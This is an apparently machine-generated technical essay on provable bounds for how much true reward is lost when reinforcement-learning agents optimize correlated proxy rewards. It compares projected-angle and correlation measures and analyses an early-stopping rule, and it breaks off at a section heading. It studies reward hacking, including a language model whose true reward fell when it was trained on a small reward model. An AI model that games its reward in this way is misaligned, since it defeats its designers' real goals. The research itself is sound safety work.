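# Provable bounds on true-reward loss when optimizing correlated proxy rewards

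## Proxy rewards, occupancy measures and what a bound must say

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that scores each action in each situation. Designers can rarely write down or measure a reward that expresses everything they want (the true reward), so they train the agent on a substitute that is easier to compute (the proxy reward). The proxy usually tracks the true reward fairly well over ordinary behaviour. But training pushes the agent towards the behaviour with the highest proxy reward, where the proxy may no longer track the true reward. A small number of theorems give upper bounds on how much true reward a designer can lose in this way.

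*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a clear example of this loss in a traffic simulator. Cars on an on-ramp try to merge onto a highway. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and a trained policy sets the acceleration of the rest. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Small neural networks learned to merge their cars, which slowed the highway traffic a little, while larger networks learned to keep their cars stopped on the ramp. Cars on the highway greatly outnumber cars on the ramp, so the average speed went up. But the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations, and the average commute time rose sharply.

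*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) repeated the experiment and measured how much true reward was lost. A policy that imitated a standard model of human driving earned a true reward of −2.28 thousand. Training on average speed alone gave −57.38 thousand, about 25 times worse. Training directly on the true reward, which is possible only because this is a simulator, gave −0.93 thousand. Speed looked like a sensible proxy because higher speeds went with shorter commutes under human-like driving. Pan and colleagues measured the same relationship in traffic produced by their own trained policies and found a negative correlation.

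### Policies as points, rewards as directions

The theorems share one model of the problem, the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves it to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π fixes the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less: reward at step t carries weight γᵗ. The return of a policy under a reward R is the discounted reward it collects on average,

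J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights sum to one, so a return is on the same scale as a single-step reward.

The other basic quantity is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Combining the two definitions gives the return as a weighted average of rewards, J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a), where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. This is the inner product of two vectors, one listing the policy's occupancies and the other listing the rewards in the same order. Geometrically, the policy is a point, the reward vector gives a direction, and the return is how far the point lies in that direction, times the length of the reward vector.

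Papers scale occupancy measures differently. Laidlaw and colleagues include the factor (1 − γ), as do Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) leave it out in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, so their occupancies sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The choice changes lengths and returns but not angles. Occupancies below sum to one unless stated otherwise.

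*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with two states, 0 and 1, where each action names the next state. The agent starts in either state with probability one half, and γ = 0.5. Under the policy that always goes to 0, the agent is in state 0 half the time at the first step, which has weight 0.5. It is always in state 0 at later steps, which together have the other 0.5. Its share of time in state 0 is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75. The table gives the same calculation for all four deterministic policies and for a policy that tosses a coin at every step. The last column uses the paper's reward of 0, 3, 2 and 1 for the four state-action pairs, in the order of the columns.

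| Policy | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Always switch | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Toss a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

Not every set of four shares is achievable. The time a policy spends in a state has to match the time that flows into it, either from the starting distribution or from earlier steps:

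Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · P(s₀ = s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · μ(s, a).

These equations are linear, so together with the requirement that no share is negative, they define a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Karwowski and colleagues prove that its corners are exactly the deterministic policies and that it has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, for |S| states and |A| actions. To prove the claim about corners, they start with the occupancy of any policy that randomizes and choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the first policy also uses. They subtract as large a multiple of the deterministic occupancy as possible, until some entry reaches zero. The remainder, rescaled, is a valid occupancy with less randomness. Repeating this until no randomness remains expresses the original occupancy as a weighted average of deterministic ones.

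In the example, the polytope is two-dimensional. Let x be the share of time spent moving from 0 to 1 and y the share spent moving from 1 to 0. The flow equations determine the remaining shares, and the achievable points form a kite with corners at (0, 0) for always staying, (0.25, 0) for always going to 1, (0.5, 0.5) for always switching and (0, 0.25) for always going to 0. The coin-tossing policy is at (0.25, 0.25), halfway between always staying and always switching. Tossing a coin at every step therefore gives the same occupancy as tossing one coin at the start to choose between those two policies.

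Substituting x and y into the reward above gives a return of J = 0.5 + 4x, so the four reward entries reduce to a single direction along the x axis. A reward of 1 for moving from 0 to 1, and 0 for everything else, gives J = x and ranks every policy in the same order, although the two lists of numbers look unrelated. Training is a path through the kite, and training to the limit means going as far as possible in the reward's direction, which always leads to a corner (or, in a tie, to an edge or face that contains one).

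### Three kinds of promise

Results about proxy training come with different guarantees, and it is easy to credit a paper with a stronger one than it proves.

Karwowski and colleagues give a guarantee that applies within a single training run. They study Goodharting, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which the true return first rises and then falls as the agent optimizes the proxy harder. They found this drop in 19.3% of 30,400 trials on small grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments. Their early-stopping rule prevents the drop if the designer knows an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true reward vectors. However, the guarantee only compares the policy with earlier points in the same run, which starts from a policy that acts at random. In the traffic example, a run could avoid any drop and still end with a policy that does much worse than an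 ordinary human driver.

A different guarantee compares the trained policy with a reference policy that the designer already trusts, and requires J(π, R) to be at least J(π_ref, R). Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a failure of this inequality when the agent has optimized a correlated proxy, and they prevent it by penalizing the trained policy's occupancy for straying from the reference's. In their traffic experiment, the guarantee would exclude the −57.38 thousand but accept −2.28 thousand, regardless of how far that is from −0.93 thousand. Their bound can certify an improvement over the reference when it is positive, but it isn't always positive. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an environment where some policy beats the reference on both rewards but the bound is never above zero. The newer bound of Liu and colleagues also measures gains from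 the reference policy.

A designer would most like a guarantee that the trained policy comes close to the best achievable true return. This is easy to prove if the proxy return lies within ε of the true return for every policy. The policy that is best on the proxy then falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε, because the proxy return is at most ε too high for that policy and at most ε too low for the optimal one. But the premise may not hold. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that in realistic cases of reward hacking, the two rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, and a car parked on a ramp is one such case.

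Without that premise, the bounds guarantee little. Laidlaw and colleagues can show that the trained policy is near-optimal if the reference policy already was. Karwowski and colleagues bound the shortfall from the true optimum for reward vectors of length one, but their bound is the full diameter of the polytope minus the distance that training has covered, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the rewards. In the two-state example, the diameter is 1.12 and the distance from the coin-tossing policy to the always-switch corner is 0.5. Even if the proxy is perfect and training ends at the optimum, the bound allows a shortfall of 0.62, when the real one is zero.

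So the usual guarantees are that true reward does not drop during training, or that the trained policy is no worse than a reference policy. Not training at all trivially satisfies both, since the true reward never changes and the policy remains the reference policy. The value of such a theorem therefore depends on how much training it permits before the guarantee stops holding.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

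No useful bound can be proved without an assumption about how the two rewards are related, since the true reward might be the proxy with its sign flipped. A designer might hope that a weak and natural assumption is enough, for example that the proxy may miss some distinctions that matter but never ranks a worse option above a better one.

Skalse and colleagues made this hope precise and showed that it mostly fails. They call two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that one reward gives π a strictly higher return and the other gives π′ a strictly higher return. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may treat policies as tied when the true reward separates them, but it can never reverse a strict preference. Their theorem has these conditions:

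- The environment has finitely many states and actions, with more than one action and every state reachable. The reward depends only on the current state and action (a reward that also depends on the next state reduces to this by averaging).
- The set of policies contains an open set. Somewhere in it there is a policy whose action probabilities one can nudge slightly in any direction without leaving the set.
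- Neither reward is trivial on the set, meaning that neither gives every policy in it the same return.

Under these conditions, if the two rewards are unhackable, they rank all policies in the set identically, whatever the transition probabilities are.

This is because an open set of policies corresponds to an open patch of the polytope, where each return is a linear function with its own gradient. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, moving in some direction raises one return and lowers the other. A short enough step in that direction stays inside the patch, so the policies at its two endpoints are a hackable pair.

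The kite gives a numerical example of this. The true return is still J = 0.5 + 4x, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for every switch of state, so its return is x + y. The policy that always goes to 1 has a proxy return of 0.25 and a true return of 1.5. A policy that switches with probability 0.4 from either state is at (0.2, 0.2), with a proxy return of 0.4 but a true return of only 1.3. An optimizer that moved from the first policy to the second would raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

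The rewards (0, 3, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0) rank all policies in the same order, although they are not multiples of each other. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the theorem when they summarize it as requiring the proxy to equal the true reward up to scaling. This extra freedom in choosing a proxy does not help someone who does not know the true reward.

Considering only policies that training is likely to reach does not help either. The policies within any fixed margin of the best return contain an open set, and so do the almost deterministic policies, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to both. The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies. On the four deterministic policies of the example, the switch-counting proxy never reverses a strict preference, though it does create and break ties. Skalse and colleagues proved that a non-trivial proxy of this sort exists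 for every finite set with at least two distinct occupancies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from that result, that the occupancies must not all lie on one line. Along a line, every non-trivial return either rises or falls throughout, so any two of them rank the policies in either the same order or opposite orders.

The finite case is of limited use because most training methods adjust action probabilities continuously. A neural network with fewer adjustable parameters than the polytope has dimensions can reach only a thin slice of it that contains no open set, and the theorem does not cover such slices. Skalse and colleagues give one infinite set of this type that admits a safe, non-equivalent proxy and another, built from the same policies and rewards, where the proxy fails.

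Their definition is also very strict, as they acknowledge. It counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely it is to arise in training. The switch-counting proxy is hackable, but fully optimizing it would lead to the always-switch corner, which is also the true optimum, so a hackable proxy may do no harm. The theorem shows that no guarantee can hold for every step from one policy to another unless the proxy ranks policies as the true reward does.

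A useful bound therefore has to give up some of that generality. In practice, it must both assume a number for how closely the rewards agree and restrict where training may take the policy. Liu and colleagues assume a known correlation between proxy and true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. They note that this doesn't constrain the true reward on pairs the reference policy never visits, where it may be arbitrarily bad. For example, human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so a correlation measured on human driving is very little help in predicting what happens when a car does.

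## Two ways to measure how close a proxy is to the true reward

The early-stopping theorems use an angle to measure the agreement between proxy and true reward, while the theorems about staying close to a reference policy use a correlation. Although a correlation is also the cosine of an angle, the two measures can give opposite results. In the two-state example, a proxy can have a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward and still rank all policies in exactly the opposite order.

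### The projected angle

The plain angle between two reward vectors is a poor measure of how close they are. The rewards (0, 3, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0) rank all policies identically, yet they are 37° apart. This is possible because occupancies can't vary in all four dimensions. Raising x by one unit changes the four shares by (−2, 1, 0, 1), and raising y by one unit changes them by (1, 0, 1, −2). The difference between any two policies' occupancies is a combination of these two directions, so the part of a reward that is perpendicular to both adds the same amount to every policy's return.

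Karwowski and colleagues therefore project both rewards onto the directions in which occupancies can vary, and take the angle θ between the projections. The projection of (0, 3, 2, 1) is (−1.6, 1.2, 0.8, −0.4). The projection of (0, 1, 0, 0) is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1), exactly a quarter of that, so θ = 0. The proxy that counts switches of state, (0, 1, 1, 0), has the projection (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and its angle to the true reward (0, 3, 2, 1) is given by

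cos θ = 2 / (√4.8 × 1) = 0.913, so θ = 24.1°.

When neither projection is zero, θ = 0 if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, for the same reason as in the unhackability theorem.

The projection used here is onto directions along the polytope, for which the equivalence holds. This corrects the definition from Karwowski and colleagues, who describe projecting onto the span of the occupancy measures. That span also includes the direction from the origin to the polytope. Read literally, their definition would put (0, 3, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0) about 11° apart, and adding a constant to one reward would change the angle.

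The projection removes what reinforcement learning researchers call potential-based shaping. Designers use shaping to give an agent more frequent feedback. They choose a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, write out why this can't change the ranking of policies. The discounted sum of the added terms is

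γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). All policies start from the same distribution of states, so every return shifts by the same constant, −(1 − γ) · E[Φ(s₀)] in the scaling used here. The shared start matters: for behaviours with different starting distributions, Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping can reverse a preference.

In the example, the reward (0, 3, 2, 1) minus its projection is (1.6, 1.8, 1.2, 1.4), which is the shaping term for a potential of −3.2 in state 0 and −2.8 in state 1. In general, a potential has one free number per state, which is why the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, |S| fewer than the number of entries in a reward, |S||A|.

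The projected angle is one of the STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics, a family of reward distances that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues introduced in *STARC* (2023). Some changes to a reward, such as shaping, leave the difference between any two policies' returns unchanged. A STARC metric replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by such changes. It then scales the representatives to unit size and measures the distance between them. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

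These distances also bound how much true return can be lost by optimizing the proxy. If a designer switches from one policy to another with at least as high a proxy return, the loss of true return, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst achievable true returns, is at most a constant U times the distance. For any pair of rewards, at least one such switch loses a fraction no smaller than another constant L times the distance. Both constants depend on the environment, and the theorems prove only that they exist, so a designer can't use these results alone to work out how small the angle must be to keep the loss acceptable.

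The paper's experiments covered 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. One STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC, an earlier distance that does not use the environment's transition probabilities. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed EPIC.

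### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues begin with how designers come up with proxies. A designer, they argue, usually imagines some ordinary range of behaviour and picks a reward that captures the goal within it. They therefore ask for agreement only on the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. A proxy R̃ is r-correlated with the true reward R if r is positive and

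E[ (R̃(s, a) − J(π_ref, R̃)) / σ_R̃ · (R(s, a) − J(π_ref, R)) / σ_R ] = r.

The average is over state-action pairs, weighted by the reference policy's occupancy. The two returns are the mean rewards over those pairs, and σ_R̃ and σ_R are the rewards' standard deviations. This is the Pearson correlation, and it applies whether the proxy is written by hand or learned from data.

A correlated proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that excludes rewards nobody would call a proxy. The condition r > 0 rules out −R, for example, which lowers the true return when optimized but was never a reasonable stand-in for R. The definition also needs a threshold to separate a language model that learns to write nonsense, which has hacked its reward, from one that learns to write mediocre answers,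 which has not obviously done so. The reference policy's true return is a natural threshold, because a designer whose trained policy falls below it would have done better to use the reference policy.

Earlier work on robust decision-making assumed instead that the two rewards differ by at most some constant on every state-action pair, an assumption that fails for the car parked on the ramp. Correlation allows gaps of any size, as long as they occur where the reference policy rarely or never goes. The correlation-based definition of hacking is also weaker than that of Skalse, Howe and colleagues, who count it as hacking if the two rewards rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the correlation-based definition and makes the same comparison.

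Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five settings: the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political downside of restrictions, an insulin controller whose proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin, a language model trained on a small reward model with a larger one standing in for the true reward, and a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and training on it without restraint pushed the true return below the reference policy's. In the language-model case, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The definition therefore covers the standard examples, but the results don't establish how often correlated proxies are hackable, since most of these settings were already known for reward hacking.

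### What separates the two angles

The correlation r is also the cosine of an angle. We centre each reward by subtracting its mean under the reference policy, and define the inner product of two rewards f and g as Σ μ_ref(s, a) · f(s, a) · g(s, a). The length of a centred reward is its standard deviation, and r is the inner product of the two centred rewards divided by the product of their lengths.

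With the coin-tossing policy as the reference, all four pairs have weight 0.25. The switch-counting proxy and the true reward (0, 3, 2, 1) then have r = 0.894, which corresponds to an angle of 26.6°, while the projected angle θ is 24.1°. The angles differ slightly because centring removes only the dimension of shaping that adds the same constant to every entry, whereas the projection removes all |S| dimensions. Applying the formula for r to the two projected rewards gives 0.913, which equals cos θ. Unlike the projected angle, r keeps the rest of the shaping and weights each pair by how often the reference policy visits it.

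Adding shaping to the switch-counting proxy, with a potential of 4 in state 0 and 0 in state 1, changes the proxy to (−2, −3, 3, 0) and its return from x + y to x + y − 1. Every policy keeps its rank and θ is still 24.1°, but r is now exactly zero. With a potential of 40, r is −0.18. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this reward is no longer a correlated proxy. Fully optimizing it still leads to the always-switch policy, which is the true optimum. A large enough shaping term accounts for nearly all of the proxy's variance, so r approaches the correlation between the shaping term and the true reward, which is often close to zero.

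Shaping can also inflate r. For example, the proxy could be the exact negative of the true reward (0, 3, 2, 1). Adding the same shaping to both, with a potential of 10 in state 0 and 0 in state 1, changes the true reward to (−5, −7, 7, 1) and the proxy to (−5, −13, 3, −1). Under the coin-tossing policy, r = 0.93, but the true return is 4x − 2 and the proxy return is −4x − 3, so θ = 180°. The correlation is high because both rewards are now strongly negative for leaving state 0 and positive for entering it, but the shared shaping that causes this doesn't change how either reward ranks policies.

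The problem remains when there is only one step. Laidlaw and colleagues model the usual training of chatbots with γ = 0, where the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response. Shaping then adds a separate constant to the reward for each prompt. A proxy could rank the responses to every prompt perfectly and still have a low r, because its scores are too high for some prompts and too low for others.

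*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls it crucial for direct comparisons of rewards to treat shaped versions of the same reward as equivalent. EPIC does this by averaging over states and actions in a way that cancels any shaping, then taking a correlation. A designer can similarly remove shaping from the proxy before measuring r, since this doesn't change which policies the proxy favours.

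**Weighting.** Now let the proxy be (0, 3, 2, 1) and the true reward (0, −3, −2, 1), so that the two agree about staying put and disagree about switching. The projected angle is 147° whatever the reference policy. The correlation depends on how often the reference policy switches:

| Chance that the reference policy switches at each step | r |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.59 |
| 50% | −0.85 |

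If the reference policy never switches, the proxy correlates perfectly with the true reward but is still hackable. Optimizing the proxy leads to constant switching, and the true return falls from 0.5 to −2.5.

Gleave and colleagues built a case like this. In a simulated maze, their "Mirage" reward matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward over the transitions of different policies. The distances correspond to correlations of 0.999 for a policy that moves at random and almost 1 for an expert, since neither is likely to go near the spot. Over a mixture of the two policies, the correlation drops to 0.68, because the mixture often gets around the wall and then strays. Training on Mirage gave a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for training on the true reward. So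 even after shaping is removed, a proxy with a correlation above 0.99 can lead to a very bad outcome if the data come from a narrow set of behaviours.

The projected angle has the opposite weakness, since it counts every direction equally, including those in which no sensible policy would move. For example, in a one-step problem with 1,000 actions, the proxy might match the true reward on the ten actions a person would consider and be unrelated to it on the other 990. If both rewards have the same mean and spread in the two groups, cos θ is 0.01 and θ is over 89°, almost as bad as for a random proxy. For a reference policy that chooses among the ten sensible actions, however, r = 1. A designer who intends to stay near those ten actions would learn very little from the angle.

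### Single steps, trajectories and policies

The correlation r compares the proxy and true rewards at single steps, whereas a designer usually judges whole trajectories (complete runs of states and actions) or the policies that produce them. A correlation of 0.9 therefore does not necessarily mean that the proxy is usually right about which behaviour is better. In the example with r = 0.93, the proxy reverses every ranking. r compares complete outputs only when an episode lasts a single step, as in the chatbot setting, and even then it mixes comparisons within a prompt with comparisons between prompts.

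Gleave and colleagues tried correlating the total returns of whole episodes as a baseline. If every episode starts in the same state and runs indefinitely, shaping doesn't affect this correlation, because it adds the same constant to each return. With random starting states, the added term −Φ(s₀) varies between episodes, and shaping both rewards can push the correlation toward 1 or −1. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, two equivalent rewards had an episode-return correlation of only about 0.37.

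Muslimani and colleagues compare rankings instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes pairs of trajectories, or of probability distributions over trajectories, that a person has ranked and checks whether the returns put them in the same order. Without ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same formula. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, more than staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The reward gets five of the six comparisons right and scores (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Shaping doesn't change the score when the alternatives share their starting distribution. But the score records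 only the order of the alternatives, not the size of the differences, so it can't replace θ or r, which the bounds of Karwowski and colleagues and of Laidlaw and colleagues need.

### What a user of each measure must know

Neither measure depends on the units of the rewards, and neither can be computed from the proxy alone. Each requires different knowledge about the true reward and the environment.

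| | Projected angle θ | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Not needed | Needed, with samples of the states and actions it visits |
| Environment | Discount factor and transition probabilities, or the ability to sample transitions | Only what the reference policy's visits reveal |
| True reward | Enough to put an upper limit on θ over all directions in which policies can differ | Enough to determine r on the pairs that the reference policy visits |
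| Form of the rewards | Any shaped version gives the same θ | The particular versions matter, including any shaping |

For θ, the requirement in the true-reward row is the hardest to meet, because an upper limit on the angle is a claim about behaviour that people may never have observed, such as cars parking on an on-ramp.

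## Stopping before the true reward can fall

Karwowski and colleagues use the projected angle θ to derive a rule for when to stop training. They follow training's path through the polytope and ask where true return could start to fall.

A problem with one state and three actions shows how this works. With a single state, a policy's occupancies are its action probabilities, so the polytope is a triangle with one corner per action. The proxy reward is (1, 0.8, 0) and the true reward is (0.8, 1, 0), so the proxy correctly ranks the third action last but swaps the other two. Training starts from the policy that picks each action with probability one third, which has a return of 0.6 under both rewards.

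Subtracting a reward's mean projects it onto the directions along this triangle. The proxy becomes (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) and the true reward (0.2, 0.4, −0.6). Both have length 0.748, and cos θ = 0.52/0.56 = 0.929, so the angle between them is θ = 21.8°.

### Where the path bends

Steepest ascent moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy return most per unit of distance without leaving the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues take the formal definition from *The steepest-ascent method for the linear programming problem* (Denel, Fiorot and Huard, 1981). They expect most training methods to follow a roughly similar path because those methods also climb a gradient.

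Inside the polytope, optimization can move in any direction, and the proxy return rises fastest in the direction parallel to the projected proxy. In the example, for every 0.6 of probability that the third action loses, the first gains 0.4 and the second gains 0.2. The third action's probability reaches zero at the policy (0.556, 0.444, 0). By then the proxy return has risen from 0.6 to 0.911 and the true return from 0.6 to 0.889.

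The projected proxy still points towards taking more probability from the third action, which has none left, so the path has to change direction. *A Unifying Perspective on Descent Directions for Constrained Minimization and Switching Criteria* (Gupta, Mortagy and Pokutta, 2020) proves that the steepest available direction at a boundary is the projection of the gradient onto the set of available directions. Here that direction runs along the edge between the first two actions, so the path moves probability from the second action to the first until it reaches (1, 0, 0). The proxy return rises from 0.911 to 1, but the true return falls from 0.889 to 0.8.

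This is a Goodhart drop, and in this model only a wall can cause one. If training starts away from the walls and θ is below 90°, the true return must rise along the first segment. Each wall after that changes the direction of travel, and the new direction may lower the true return. This can happen only if the wall's outward normal (the perpendicular direction that points out of the polytope) makes a smaller angle with the projected proxy than the true reward does. In the example, these angles are 10.9° and 21.8°. The condition isn't sufficient, because the true return would have risen on both segments if the true reward had been 21.8° from the proxy on the other side.

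The walls also become more dangerous as training goes on, because the proxy gain per unit of distance never rises along the path. If a segment were followed by a steeper one, a straight line from the start of the first to the end of the second would stay inside the polytope, which is convex. The line would collect the same total proxy gain as the two segments over a distance no longer than theirs. Its gain per unit of distance would therefore be at least their average, which is higher than the first segment's. The first segment then wouldn't be the steepest direction available, which contradicts the definition of the path.

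Where the path bends, the straight line is shorter than the two segments together, so the gain per unit of distance falls. In the example, it falls from 0.748 on the first segment to 0.141 on the second. A lower gain means that the proxy's direction is closer to the normal of the wall the path is following, so a smaller difference between the true reward and the proxy can make the true return fall.

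Gupta and colleagues show that when the objective is curved, meaning its gradient changes from place to place, a path of this kind can repeatedly leave a wall and return to it. The proof above doesn't depend on which walls the path touches.

### A test for a single step

The designer doesn't know the true reward, only that its projected angle to the proxy is at most θ. Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues states exactly when a change from policy π_A to policy π_B is safe for every reward that meets this description. Write P for the projection onto directions along the polytope and ‖·‖ for length. For θ below 90°, no reward within θ of the proxy gives π_B a lower return than π_A if and only if

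(J(π_B, R̃) − J(π_A, R̃)) / ‖μ_B − μ_A‖ ≥ sin θ · ‖PR̃‖.

The left side is the proxy gain divided by the distance between the two occupancy measures. Rescaling the occupancies doesn't change this ratio, because it multiplies the gain and the distance by the same factor.

The proof uses only angles. Let α be the angle between the step μ_B − μ_A and the projected proxy. The proxy gain is the inner product of the two, so the left side of the condition equals ‖PR̃‖ cos α. The condition then becomes cos α ≥ sin θ, or equivalently α + θ ≤ 90°.

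- Suppose α + θ is at most 90°. The angle between the step and the true reward can't exceed the angle from the step to the proxy plus the angle from the proxy to the true reward. It is therefore at most 90°, and the true return can't fall.
- Suppose α + θ is more than 90°. Start from the projected proxy and tilt it directly away from the step, by θ or until it points exactly opposite to the step, whichever comes first. The tilted vector is a reward within θ of the proxy and makes an angle of more than 90° with the step, so its return falls.

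In the example, the first step is parallel to the projected proxy, so cos α = 1 and the step passes for any θ below 90°. On the second step, the proxy gains 0.089 over a distance of 0.629, or 0.141 per unit. Dividing by ‖PR̃‖ gives 0.189, which is below the threshold of sin 21.8° = 0.371, so the step fails. The example's true reward is also the worst case in the proof, since it is the proxy's projection tilted the full 21.8° away from the second step.

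Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for angles up to 180°, but it is false above 90°, where no step is safe. The sine in the threshold decreases above 90°. At θ = 180° the threshold would be zero, so every step that raised the proxy return would count as safe for every possible reward, including the negative of the proxy.

### The stopping rule and the worst case

The rule applies this test to each successive pair of policies and stops at the first policy whose next step fails it. In the example, it stops at (0.556, 0.444, 0), where the true return is highest along the path.

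The guarantee against a drop holds even without steepest ascent, because the theorem covers any two policies, including two checkpoints from an ordinary training run. If every step taken has passed the test, the true return has never fallen from one checkpoint to the next. With steepest ascent, or any other method whose proxy gain per unit of distance never rises, once one step fails, all later ones would fail too. Other methods lack this property, so the rule may stop training before a stretch that would have passed.

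Implementations of the rule should follow the corollary, because the paper's pseudocode reverses the loop condition in both the first version and the conference version. The loop continues while the gain is at or below the threshold. In the three-action example, the gain from the first step is far above the threshold, so the loop would end at once and return the untrained policy. The blog post by Karwowski and colleagues states the condition correctly.

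The drawback of the rule is that it may stop to protect candidate rewards other than the actual true reward. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping at 0.911 would have given up the last 0.089 of return. Karwowski and colleagues say that continuing just past the stopping point would lower the return for exactly one of the candidate rewards. That would be so if the path turned gradually until it reached the threshold, but its direction jumps at a wall. In the example, the candidates cover a range of 43.6°, from 21.8° on one side of the proxy to 21.8° on the other. The second step would lower the return for those between 10.9° and 21.8° on one side, a quarter of the range, and raise it for nearly all the rest.

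The rule also picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true return over the candidate rewards, provided that the gain per unit of distance keeps falling (Corollary 1). The candidates here all have the same projected length, since scaling a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the ranking either, but it does change the return, so the comparison needs a baseline, and the starting policy is a natural one.

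With that baseline, the claim is true when the rule stops at the first bend. By then, every reward at the full angle θ has gained the same amount, and rewards closer to the proxy have gained more. Even the steepest direction from the bend fails the test, so moving in any direction to another policy would lower the return for some reward at the full angle. The stopping point is therefore the best in the worst case among all policies, on or off the path.

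The claim can fail after a second bend. One example has a single state with four actions, a proxy reward of (3, 2, 1, 0), a uniform starting policy and θ = 20°, which makes the threshold sin 20° = 0.342. The middle column below gives the proxy gain per unit of distance on the next step, divided by ‖PR̃‖. The last column gives the smallest gain in true return over the starting policy, among true rewards with the same projected length as the proxy.

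| Policy on the path | Ratio for the next step | Worst-case gain over the start |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.333, 0.167, 0) | 0.632 | 0.783 |
| (0.667, 0.333, 0, 0) | 0.316 | 0.957 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | none left | 0.991 |

The rule stops at the third policy because the last step would lower the return for some reward within 20°. But the final policy has a higher worst-case gain. The rewards that lose return on the last step had gained more than the minimum on the earlier steps, so they can lose some of that gain and still end above 0.957. The corollary is therefore wrong as a general statement about worst-case return, but this doesn't affect the guarantee that true return never falls along the way.

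A designer who cares about the worst case at the end of training, and doesn't mind a dip on the way, can optimize for it directly. Proposition 4 of Karwowski and colleagues gives the objective. Split the movement from the starting policy into a part parallel to the projected proxy, of length a, and a sideways part, of length b. The worst reward within θ is the one tilted fully away from the sideways movement, and the gain under it is

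‖PR̃‖ · (a cos θ − b sin θ).

Dividing by cos θ leaves the gain in proxy return minus a penalty of tan θ · ‖PR̃‖ · b. So the best worst-case policy maximizes the proxy return minus a penalty, which grows with θ, for moving perpendicular to the proxy reward. Karwowski and colleagues measure this movement from zero occupancy instead of from the starting policy, so adding a constant to the proxy can change which policy is best.

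In the three-action example, the penalized objective is 0.311 at the stopping point and 0.215 at the end of training, and the stopping point is the best policy in the whole triangle. In the four-action example, the best policy is (0.894, 0.106, 0, 0), with a worst-case gain of 0.993. The rule would never reach this policy, which isn't one of the corners of the path.

This objective, the worst-case gain, is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave (the paper's proof has "convex"), so any local maximum is also a global maximum. However, the search has to work with occupancy measures, not just policy parameters.

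### What stopping early cost in experiments

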